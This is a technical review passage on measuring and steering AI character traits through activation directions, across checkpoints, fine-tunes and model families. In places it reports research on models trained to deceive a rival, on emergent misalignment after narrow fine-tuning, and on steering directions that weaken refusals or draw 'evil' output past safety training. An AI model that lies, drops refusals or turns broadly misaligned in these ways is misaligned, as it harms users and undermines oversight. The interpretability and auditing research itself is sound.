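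The meaning of the directions may also have changed. The researchers labeled the texts they had used to extract each direction. Over pretraining, sadism became more common in the evil texts, and failure to address a problematic view became less common in the sycophantic texts. An early sycophancy direction may therefore reflect evasiveness more than a late one does.

The main findings also held in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Directions could already be extracted from its earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, and most of them also steered the finished assistant. The exception was evil, where directions extracted before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect. The coefficients also varied a lot. For impoliteness, the researchers used 0.15 on the base checkpoints and 0.7 on the assistant. They didn't choose these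 values to produce equal effects, but the difference is a reason not to assume that equal coefficients have equal effects, even within one lineage.

### Steering and measuring with an early direction

A cosine of 0.3 sounds low, but it is high for a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. Write $\hat v_0$ for the early direction and $\hat v_1$ for the final one, both scaled to length 1. Then

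$$\hat v_0 = 0.3\,\hat v_1 + 0.95\,\hat u$$

where $\hat u$ is a direction at right angles to $\hat v_1$. A push with a coefficient of 0.5 along the early direction includes a push of 0.15 along the final one, about 19 times as much as a random direction would typically provide. This may be enough to change behavior if the model largely ignores the rest. The part along $\hat u$ may also contribute, since a model can have several directions that produce the same trait, like the three for evil in the first section.

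Measurement is less forgiving, because the auditor doesn't control how the activations change. If training moves a model's default state by $a$ along $\hat v_1$ and by $b$ along $\hat u$, the score on the early direction changes by

$$\Delta s = 0.3\,a + 0.95\,b$$

Suppose $\hat v_1$ tracks sycophancy and $\hat u$ tracks formality. An increase of 10 in sycophancy alone raises the score by 3, while the same increase in formality alone raises it by 9.5. An auditor using the early direction would mistake the increase in formality for a large increase in sycophancy.

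The early direction also separates individual sycophantic and candid responses less well. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions, and the average sycophantic and candid responses are three standard deviations apart along $\hat v_1$, with no difference along $\hat u$. The final direction then has an AUROC of 0.98. Along the early direction, the gap shrinks to 0.9 standard deviations and the AUROC falls to 0.74.

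Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so a low cosine doesn't always mean a poor probe. The auditor should measure the probe's AUROC on labeled responses from the later checkpoint.

### Borrowing a direction from a fine-tuned variant

Sometimes an auditor has to reuse a direction because the model of interest won't produce the examples needed to extract one. This happened in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, an audit of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general character, the conduct of clinicians and of elementary school teachers, and the way AI agents carry out tasks. A judge rated each trait from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with the trait direction added at increasing strengths. The audit used three labels:

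- **Natural:** the unsteered rating is at least 70, and the strongest steering raises it by at most 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the unsteered rating is below 70, and steering raises it by at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the unsteered rating is below 70 and steering adds at most 10 points, or the researchers can't extract a usable direction.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable, not counting evil. All nine agentic traits, including resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Sycophancy was steerable in both.

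The differences between the models are harder to interpret than these similarities. The audit added the same multiples of each raw direction in both models, so the added vectors may have differed in size relative to each model's activations. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it rated its own responses as well as Qwen's.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples of evil, so the researchers used a public fine-tune of it that puts completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. This variant's responses had an average evil rating of 56 when it was instructed to be evil and 4 when it was instructed not to be. The researchers added the resulting direction to the activations of the original gpt-oss-20b, and its average evil rating reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. This large spread suggests that some responses were extremely evil and others not at all. The model sometimes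 still refused, after writing in its reasoning that it was heading toward harmful content.

A model may therefore have a direction for a trait even if that trait was labeled intractable. But the audit didn't test random directions of the same length for comparison, and it doesn't claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness. The borrowed direction might work partly by weakening refusal. Borrowing a direction also leaves the auditor without a high behavioral anchor in the original model, although a steered state could serve as one if its text is coherent enough for a judge to rate.

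### Frozen and newly extracted directions

An auditor who follows a trait over several checkpoints can extract the direction once and reuse it, or extract a new one at each checkpoint. A reused direction measures every checkpoint along the same axis. But if training changes how the model represents the trait, the score along that direction can fall while the behavior stays the same. A newly extracted direction reflects such changes, but its scale and zero point may differ between checkpoints.

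Suppose a model's candid, default and sycophantic states start at 2, 4 and 10 along the trait direction. The default state is then 25% of the way from the candid anchor to the sycophantic one. Further training moves all three states up by 3, to 5, 7 and 13, without changing the direction. The default state's frozen score rises from 4 to 7, but the state is still 25% of the way from the new candid anchor to the new sycophantic one.

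Both results are correct, but neither shows by itself whether the model has become more sycophantic. If a judge rates all three states higher than before, the model has changed in a way that its position between the anchors didn't show. If the ratings are unchanged, the activations moved for some other reason and the frozen score was misleading. The calibration from the previous section works in both cases if the judge rates the new anchors instead of reusing the old ratings.

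*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed how far frozen and refitted probes can disagree on the same trials. A system prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies under one version of the system prompt. He then tested the frozen probe on conversations with rivals under 14 other versions, alongside a new probe for each version.

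The frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1. Under one version of the prompt, both probes scored 1 on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one scored 0.080. An auditor with only the refitted probe might have concluded that the prompt made the model hide the truth.

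With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained on this data could learn either one. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that learned the expected answer ranks the true bits backwards. Similarly, if every sycophantic example is also warm, the extracted trait direction may capture mostly sycophancy at one checkpoint and mostly warmth at the next.

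All the prompt versions used identical weights, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between checkpoints. It also doesn't show that frozen probes are always better. On another task, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a frozen probe in a Gemma model fell to 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

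*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared a frozen probe with probes refitted at each checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of an OLMo-3 model. The probes decoded which task belonged to which entity in a list the model had just read. Over training, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the refitted probes' accuracy fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, so an auditor with only the frozen probe would have overestimated how much information had become unreadable. This task concerns short-term memory, and the results might differ for a character trait.

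Another advantage of a frozen direction is that the auditor can choose it before seeing the training results. Nadaf (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. This gave a small set of directions before any fine-tuning.

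Fine-tuning on narrow bad data then made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share was 0%, while removing the same number of random directions did not change it. This suggests that fine-tuning used directions the original model already had. However, removing them also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the intervention may have blocked more than a change of character.

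### General drift from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, and part of the shift is unrelated to the trait being trained. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait. They ran 50 neutral prompts through each copy and measured the average shift in activations from the original model. At layer 31, a single shared direction accounted for 52% of the length of the shifts.

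Their shared component alone makes the shifts look similar. If two shifts each have 52% of their length along the shared direction, and the remaining parts are at right angles to each other, their cosine is 0.52², or about 0.27. Hunter and colleagues found positive cosines for all 276 pairs, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

They also looked at pairs of traits that an analysis of behavior had placed at opposite ends of a scale, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The shifts for these pairs were not opposite. Even after they removed the shared direction, the pairs were no more opposed than random ones ($p = 0.68$). An auditor therefore can't assume that a shift away from one trait's direction means a shift toward its behavioral opposite.

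These results come from an earlier version of the study's dataset and from a base model. Part of the shared shift may have occurred because all the copies were learning to answer questions in a similar format. A model that is already an assistant might shift less, or in another direction.

Hunter and colleagues' main experiments show that drift also affects behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an assistant, on three datasets designed not to bring out any particular trait. On average, the model then showed less care for the user, refused fewer harmful requests and claimed more often to be sentient. Fine-tuning on specific traits had stronger versions of the same side effects. Care for the user fell by an average of 0.34 standard deviations after training on the neutral data and 0.99 after training that targeted other traits.

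The average side effects of fine-tuning across the 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its base model. Fine-tuning seems to partly undo the character that post-training gave the model. A change in a trait score after fine-tuning can therefore reflect a real change in character, even if that change isn't specific to the new training data.

Drift affects trait directions less than it affects shifts. If it adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, the vector cancels when one extracts the direction again:

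$$(m^+ + \delta) - (m^- + \delta) = m^+ - m^-$$

High cosines between newly extracted directions are therefore better evidence than high cosines between shifts that a trait has kept its direction. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, report such cosines for six fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. They trained each model on a different kind of harmful data and computed its direction from the difference between its harmful and harmless responses.

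The cosines between directions were 0.65 to 0.81 among the models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice. The cosine between the directions from the legal and security advice models was also 0.81, and their cosines with the medical model's direction were 0.70 to 0.72. Probes for harmful responses performed above chance in all 30 transfers between models. This is fairly good agreement for models trained on different data, but the comparison didn't include the original model, so it doesn't show how far the directions had moved from their starting point.

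In the same models, the directions for describing oneself as misaligned were less stable, with cosines from 0.13 to 0.89. Yet probes for this trait transferred even better than those for harmful responses. The same fine-tuning can therefore preserve one trait's direction better than another's, and the cosine alone does not reliably predict whether a probe will still work.

### Comparing a model before and after training

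Suppose an auditor wants to know whether fine-tuning made a model more sycophantic. The evidence above suggests the following procedure.

1. Extract the sycophancy direction from the original model several times, with different questions. The cosines between these directions show how much variation to expect without any training. Keep their average as the frozen direction.
2. Extract the direction again from the fine-tuned model, using the same instructions, questions, judge and layer. If its cosine with the frozen direction is well below the cosines between repeated extractions, the direction has probably changed. Test both directions on labeled responses from both models.
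3. Fine-tune several copies of the original model on neutral data, with the same amount of data and the same training settings. These copies show how much general drift to expect.
4. Run the same questions through all the models without a persona instruction. Project the default states onto the frozen direction and onto several random ones. Also find each default state's position between its own model's anchors.
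5. Have one judge rate all the default responses and anchors, without knowing which model wrote which response.

Suppose the original model scores 4.2 on the frozen direction, the fine-tuned model 6.0 and three neutral copies 5.1, 5.4 and 5.7. The score rose by 1.8, but neutral training alone raised it by 1.2 on average. The remaining 0.6 equals the range of the neutral copies' scores, so it is weak evidence that the training data made the model more sycophantic.

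*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used a similar control. It trained student models on number sequences from a teacher steered toward a trait, and the students' activations shifted in the direction of the steering vector. The baseline was a student trained on sequences from the unsteered teacher. When the teacher was steered with a random vector instead, the students' activations shifted along that vector too, which shows that training can move a model along a direction that represents no trait.

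Whether to subtract the drift depends on the question. A developer who wants to know what a dataset did should subtract it. A user of the fine-tuned model cares about how sycophantic it is now, whatever the cause, and for that the judge's ratings of the default responses matter more. Comparing the ratings with both internal scores helps explain a change:

| Score on the frozen direction, beyond neutral drift | Position between the model's own anchors | Judge's rating | Likely explanation |
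|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The model became more sycophantic |
| Rises | Unchanged | Rises | The anchors moved along with the default state |
| Unchanged | Rises | Rises | The trait's direction changed |
| Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Something other than sycophancy moved the activations |

Training the neutral copies is practical when the fine-tuning is small. An outside auditor usually can't produce a neutral version of the whole of post-training, from base model to finished assistant, because developers rarely publish all their data and settings. The auditor could instead score sycophancy and many unrelated traits, divide each score by its spread in the original model, and check whether sycophancy changed more than most of the others. Even then, the base model has no assistant character of its own to compare against, only the characters that its prompt describes.

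## Carrying a trait direction into another model family

Different model families don't share coordinates, although a fine-tuned model keeps most of its original ones. An auditor who wants to use Llama's sycophancy direction on Qwen first needs a map, a formula that converts one model's activations into the corresponding activations of the other.

### Fitting a map on neutral text

Researchers fit such maps by running the same texts through both models and pairing the activations. For their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, Sadeghi and Becker used 8,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles, each both in full and cut off halfway, and recorded the activation at the last token. Model families split text into tokens differently, so Sadeghi and Becker always cut at the end of a word. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, needed pairs throughout each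 text, so they matched tokens by the characters they cover. If one model's tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other's splits it into "198" and "9", they pair the activation at "1989" with the activation at "9".

The usual map from model A to model B is affine, with a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $b$, the intercept:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

Between two models with 4,096 numbers per token, $M$ has almost 17 million entries. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts, few enough that ordinary least squares would partly fit noise. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large entries:

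$$\min_{M,\,b}\; \sum_{\text{texts}} \lVert h_B - M h_A - b \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M \rVert^2$$

They chose the penalty strength $\alpha$ that predicted another 3,200 texts best. The penalty applies to $M$ but not to $b$.

A stricter alternative, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only a rotation or reflection. The method subtracts each model's average activation and computes the cross-covariance matrix $C$, which describes how B's activations vary with A's. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, $C = U S V^\top$. Leaving out the stretch gives the map $Q = U V^\top$. Between models of equal width, $Q$ preserves all lengths and angles, so it can't correct a shear or a difference in scale, but it has much less freedom to fit noise.

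Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason why such simple maps might work. They propose that models trained on similar data build their activations from the same features. If $c$ lists how strongly each feature is present in a text, then

$$h_A = F_A\,c + b_A, \qquad h_B = F_B\,c + b_B$$

where the columns of $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the features' directions in each model. Solving the equation for A and substituting the result into the equation for B gives an affine map, provided that the equation can be solved. But the same $c$ appears in both equations, so the argument assumes that a text activates every feature equally strongly in both models. An auditor who suspects that one model is more sycophantic than the other is suspecting that this assumption is false.

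The maps fit only moderately well. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new Wikipedia sentences, and 13% to 47% on the texts later used to test the transfer.

### Separate rules for steering and probing

A steering direction is a change in activation. If model A's activation moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the mapped activation moves by

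$$\big(M_{A\to B}(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b\big) = M_{A\to B}\,\delta$$

The intercept cancels, so a steering direction goes forward through the matrix.

A probe works differently because it turns an activation into a score. To use A's probe $w$ on model B, one first has to convert B's activation into A's coordinates, which requires a map fitted in the reverse direction:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top\big(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}\big) = \big(M_{B\to A}^\top w\big)^\top h_B + w^\top b_{B\to A}$$

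The vector to project B's activations onto is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w$, the probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The last term is the same number for every text.

The shear example from the discussion of raw scores shows why this matters. Model A's activations hold sycophancy and formality separately, while model B's first number is the sum of the two:

$$M_{A\to B} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{B\to A} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

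In A, the vector (1, 0) both raises sycophancy and measures it. The steering rule turns it into (1, 0) in B, and the probe rule turns it into (1, −1). A state with sycophancy 1 and formality 3 has the activation (4, 3) in B. The probe (1, −1) gives the correct sycophancy value, 4 − 3 = 1, whereas (1, 0) would give 4. But adding (1, −1) to B's activations would raise sycophancy by 2 and lower formality by 1, so it would be a poor steering vector.

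The two rules give the same vector when the map is a pure rotation, because the transpose of a rotation is its inverse. With fitted maps, using the wrong rule can ruin the transfer. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to move probes from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, the probes achieved between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the correct rule, they achieved 86% to 91%.

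Bello and colleagues use a different formula for steering, $M\delta + b$, which keeps the intercept $b$. The derivation above gives no reason to keep it. The intercept is the same for every trait, so it adds the same vector to every transferred direction and could make unrelated traits look similar in the new model.

### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

Sadeghi and Becker moved directions for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, between all three of their models, which gives six ordered pairs. They tested the directions as probes for separating true from false answers to benchmark questions, and positive from negative restaurant and shop reviews. For steering, they measured how much a direction made the model favor the true answer over the best false one (for truthfulness), or words like "great" over words like "terrible" (for sentiment). They set the steering strength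 so that every direction disturbed the target model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

They compared each transferred direction with the target model's own. For probes they used the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Since 0.5 is chance, the share of performance that a transferred probe keeps is

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

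For steering, the share is the effect of the transferred direction divided by the effect of the target's own.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
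| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance after transfer, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. The researchers had decided in advance to count at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By these criteria, only one case showed strong sharing for probes but weak sharing for steering (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma), and two showed strong sharing for both. The other nine were inconclusive because steering kept between 50% and 80%. The 12 cases also involve only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma affects eight of them.

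The probe percentages overstate how well the probes transfer, because AUROC changes slowly near its maximum. If scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.97 means that the two groups' averages are 2.66 standard deviations apart. A transferred probe with two thirds of that separation has an AUROC of 0.895, which is 84% of the original above-chance performance. The transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the original separation, and by this measure they beat steering in nine cases rather than 11.

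Probes built with the standard persona-vector recipe will probably perform worse, because the recipe takes a plain difference between averages, without the covariance adjustment these probes used. Gemma's plain differences were already poor probes in Gemma, and after transfer to Llama and Qwen their AUROC was 0.52 to 0.58, barely above chance.

Successful transfer is some evidence that two directions represent the same thing, and it can reveal agreement that their cosine misses. The sentiment directions that Sadeghi and Becker carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own plain direction, but they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as its own direction did. Most of the length of Gemma's plain direction probably has nothing to do with sentiment, so another direction can steer sentiment without pointing the same way.

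Neither truthfulness nor sentiment is a character trait, though. These probes test what a model recognizes in a text. As with flattery, that may differ from how the model tends to behave.

A third concept in the study is closer to a disposition. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 trivia questions and allowed it to answer "I don't know". They then trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether it would fail to give a correct answer in six attempts. Most such failures were abstentions. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. On questions the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, transferred steering directions produced 30% to 79% as many extra abstentions as the target's own direction.

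### Larger models in the same family

Transfer is easier between different sizes of one family, because they share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred directions between Llama 3 models without running any text through them. A model chooses the next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The Llama 3 models have the same vocabulary, so their stored vectors can be paired by token, and the researchers fitted a linear map on 100,000 of these pairs.

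They then carried directions from the 1B and 3B models into the 8B model for seven behaviors, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model's goals). They tested the directions on questions with two answers, only one of which showed the behavior. In most cases, the probability of that answer changed with steering strength much as it did with the 8B model's own direction. These traits are closer to character than truthfulness or sentiment, but the result covers only one model family and forced-choice questions.

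The vocabulary also gives a rough check of what a transferred direction represents. Lee and colleagues transferred a direction for short-sightedness, such as preferring a million dollars today to a billion next year, from the 8B model to the 3B model. The tokens closest to it included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate", while those closest to the 3B model's own direction included "straightforward" and "simple".

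Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of text. A direction that suppresses refusals in the small model worked about as well in the large model as the large model's own direction, though they rated only 15 responses at each steering strength. On multiple-choice tests, the effects of the transferred directions and the large model's own directions were highly correlated for most behaviors. They mention that a concurrent study had mixed or negative results with affine maps, and they leave transfer between model families as an open question because the tokenizers differ.

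A later paper, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), covered a much wider range of model sizes. It built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that discourages the model from expressing doubt about its own reasoning, such as starting a paragraph with "Wait", and used affine maps to carry the direction into Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On 400 math problems, the direction shortened the output by 30% to 35% in every model, whereas random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer. It also shortened the output more than directions extracted directly in the 8B and 30B models by subtracting averages.

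The right steering strength did not carry over with the direction. Vitenko measured strength relative to the activation's length and tuned it on separate questions, aiming for a similar saving in each model. The chosen strengths were 1.0 for the 1.7B model, 0.75 for the 8B and 30B models, and 1.5 for the 235B model. Even within this one family, the same relative strength would not have had the same effect in every model.

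Vitenko also tested whether tools trained on the small model could read the larger ones. The tools were two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. The rebuilt activations explained 63% of the variance in the originals for the 1.7B model, compared with 33% for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model, which were both read through the maps. The descriptions also captured little that was specific to the larger model. Differences between the two models' descriptions correlated only weakly (0.07 to 0.19) with differences in how likely the models were to start doubting. Steering a larger model with a small model's direction is therefore much easier than using the small model to read the larger model's own tendencies.

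### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a small neural network that learns one list of features for two models. Each feature has a direction in each model. For every token, the crosscoder computes how strongly each feature is present, then reconstructs each model's activation as the sum of that model's feature directions, weighted by these strengths. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It had 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active for a typical token.

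Some features should matter in only one model. Researchers using an ordinary crosscoder look for these by checking which features have a very short direction in the other model, but training favors features that help reconstruct both. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for Llama and 5% for Qwen in advance, and shared the rest between both models. A feature reserved for Qwen contributes nothing to the reconstruction of Llama's activations.

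Qwen's exclusive features included one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. Steering with either feature strongly changed the model it came from. When the researchers carried the feature over to the other model with a separately fitted linear map, it had almost no effect. The method can also reveal differences that nobody thought to look for. When the researchers compared gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that makes gpt-oss-20b refuse requests for copyrighted text.

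The method is better at suggesting differences to test than at establishing them. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's exclusive feature, which doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept. Most of the exclusive features didn't reflect any meaningful difference in behavior, and the feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only four of five training runs. In simulations with known features, dividing the list recovered more of the truly exclusive ones but usually also mislabeled more of the others.

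To carry a trait direction across, the researchers used only the shared features. They extracted persona vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" in Llama with the standard recipe. For each vector $v^A$, they found the ten shared features whose Llama directions $d_i^A$ had the highest cosine with it, then averaged the same features' Qwen directions $d_i^B$, using the cosines as weights:

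$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

Finally, they rescaled the result to the length of the original Llama vector. None of the three persona vectors was already on the list of features. The highest cosine with any single feature was 0.38 for "sycophantic", 0.35 for "evil" and 0.26 for "hallucinating".

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Qwen with the translated "sycophantic" vector and present sample replies side by side with those of the steered Llama, which they call strikingly similar. This is direct evidence about a character trait crossing from one family to another, but it is qualitative. The samples show that the vector can make Qwen sycophantic, but not how strong its effect is compared with that of Qwen's own sycophancy vector. For the two political features, by contrast, they had a judge rate replies to 30 prompts at each of several steering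 strengths.

A crosscoder also can't serve as a common scale for character. Before training, the researchers rescaled the activations to the same typical length in both models, so the unit is arbitrary. Each shared feature also has only one strength per token, computed from both models together. If a text activates a flattery feature more strongly in Qwen than in Llama, that number won't show the difference.

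### Why successful transfer does not give a common scale

The tests of transfer don't depend on a common unit or zero, because the AUROC uses only the order of a model's scores. If candid responses score 1, 2 and 4 and sycophantic ones score 3, 5 and 6, the sycophantic response scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. Multiplying all the scores by 10 and adding 50 leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89. This is why Sadeghi and Becker could ignore the constant term in the probe rule.

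In the trivia experiment, the three models abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, a substantial difference in disposition that the AUROC doesn't measure. The transferred probes performed well because they ranked each model's questions in roughly the right order, which they could have done whether the model abstained often or rarely. The steering tests don't provide a unit for comparing models either, since the researchers reset the length or strength of each direction in the new model.

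One might still hope to get a common scale from the map itself, by converting model A's activations into B's coordinates and projecting both onto B's sycophancy direction. But fitting the intercept removes any difference between the models' average scores on the fitting texts. At the minimum of the ridge formula, its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero:

$$-2\sum_{\text{texts}} (h_B - M h_A - b) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b = \bar h_B - M \bar h_A$$

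where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average activations over the fitting texts. The average of A's mapped activations is then

$$M \bar h_A + b = \bar h_B$$

which is exactly B's own average. The two averages therefore have the same projection onto every direction, including the one for sycophancy. This is true for any matrix $M$ and any penalty strength. A Procrustes map has the same effect if one adds the averages back after rotating.

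Consider two models with one number per activation and four requests for feedback. Model A's raw score equals its sycophancy. Model B is 30 points more sycophantic on every request, and its raw score is twice its sycophancy plus 5. Fitting a map from B to A, without a penalty, gives these results:

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, sycophancy and raw score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
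| Model B, sycophancy | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B, raw score | 85 | 105 | 125 | 145 | 115 |
| Model B, mapped score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

The fitted map multiplies B's raw score by 0.5 and subtracts 32.5, and it fits the data perfectly. But the correct conversion would subtract only 2.5. The extra 30 points are the difference in character, which the regression wrongly includes in the difference in zero points.

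The regression can also get the unit wrong. If B's sycophancy were 10, 30, 50 and 70, its raw scores would be 25, 65, 105 and 145. The fitted map would multiply them by 0.25 and add 3.75, which again gives 10, 20, 30 and 40. The mapped scores would hide the fact that B reacts twice as strongly as A to the differences between the requests. When the fit is imperfect, regression also pulls predictions toward the average. If a map fitted by ordinary least squares explains half of the variance along a trait direction, the mapped scores spread only 71% as widely as the real ones, even between two models with the same character.

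Leaving out the intercept doesn't solve the problem. If the auditor only halves B's raw scores, the average is 57.5, which is close to the correct 55 only because the offset in this example is small. With an offset of 105 instead of 5, the halved scores would average 107.5 at the same level of sycophancy.

A difference between the models can still show up on texts that the auditor didn't use to fit the map. If B flatters more than A only when users ask for feedback, a map fitted on encyclopedia sentences may convert the units correctly and leave the difference visible in requests for feedback. This works only if the two models show equal amounts of the trait on the encyclopedia sentences and the map stays accurate on quite different texts. Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted their concept texts much less well than neutral ones, and an auditor could mistake such prediction errors for a difference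 in character.

Vitenko has some evidence that mapped scores can reflect differences between models. At about 960 points in reasoning texts, the 1.7B model and a larger model read the same words, and Vitenko compared how likely each was to express doubt next. Vitenko also mapped the larger model's activations back to the small model and scored both models on the small model's direction. The difference in scores correlated with the difference in probabilities at 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. The scores therefore contain some information about where one model doubts more than the other. But the correlation doesn't show which model doubts more overall, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores wouldn't change it.

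The auditor could recover an overall difference by having a judge rate both models' responses to the fitting texts. In the example with four requests, the judge would find B 30 points more sycophantic, and adding 30 to B's mapped scores would correct them. The map would still help to compare individual requests, but the judge would have determined which model is more sycophantic overall.

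## Comparing trait directions through shared prompts and relations between traits

A fitted map between two models can have millions of entries, and an auditor needs a new one for every pair of models. The auditor can instead give every model the same prompts and describe each trait direction by how it relates to the activations those prompts produce in that model. If the sycophancy directions in Llama and Qwen both point toward the activation for a request for praise and away from the activation for a math problem, they are alike in that respect, even though their coordinates are unrelated.

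*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) calls such descriptions relative representations. It illustrates them with several training runs of one small network on the same images of handwritten digits. Each run arranges the images in a similar pattern but in different coordinates, so the cosines between images stay roughly the same.

### Coordinates from reference prompts

Kim and Han's *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* applies this idea to trait directions. The researchers ran the same $N$ reference prompts through each model and recorded the activation $a_i$ at the last token of each prompt. (They call these prompts anchors, but they are unrelated to the behavioral anchors used for calibration.) They then subtracted the average activation $\mu$ and scaled each result to length 1:

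$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i - \mu}{\lVert a_i - \mu\rVert}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i$$

A trait direction $v$ becomes the list of its cosines with these $N$ vectors:

$$u = \left(\frac{\hat a_1\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},\ \dots,\ \frac{\hat a_N\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

Every model's list has $N$ entries, whatever the model's width, so the auditor can take the cosine between two models' lists. The auditor can compute a list for an individual activation in the same way, after subtracting $\mu$ from the activation.

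Suppose there are three reference prompts. Each of Model A's activations has two numbers, and its sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8). Each of Model B's activations has three numbers, and its sycophancy direction is (0, 8, −6). The table shows the activations after subtracting each model's average activation.

| Reference prompt | Activation in A | Cosine with A's direction | Activation in B | Cosine with B's direction |
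|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for feedback on a poem | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (0, 30, −40) | 0.96 |
| Question about the weather | (−4, 3) | 0 | (0, 30, 40) | 0 |
| Math problem | (0, −6) | −0.8 | (0, −60, 0) | −0.8 |

The two directions differ in length and width, but their lists are identical. Both directions point almost directly toward the poem and away from the math problem.

The cosine between two lists is not the same as the cosine between two directions, because the lists give more weight to dimensions along which the reference prompts differ a lot. Suppose the prompts have 100 times as much variance in formality as in any other dimension. Two trait directions that have nothing in common except a formality component of 0.3 have a cosine of only 0.09. But the cosine between their lists is

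$$\frac{100\times 0.3^2}{100\times 0.3^2 + 0.91} = 0.91$$

High similarity between two models' sycophancy lists is therefore informative only if lists for different traits are less similar.

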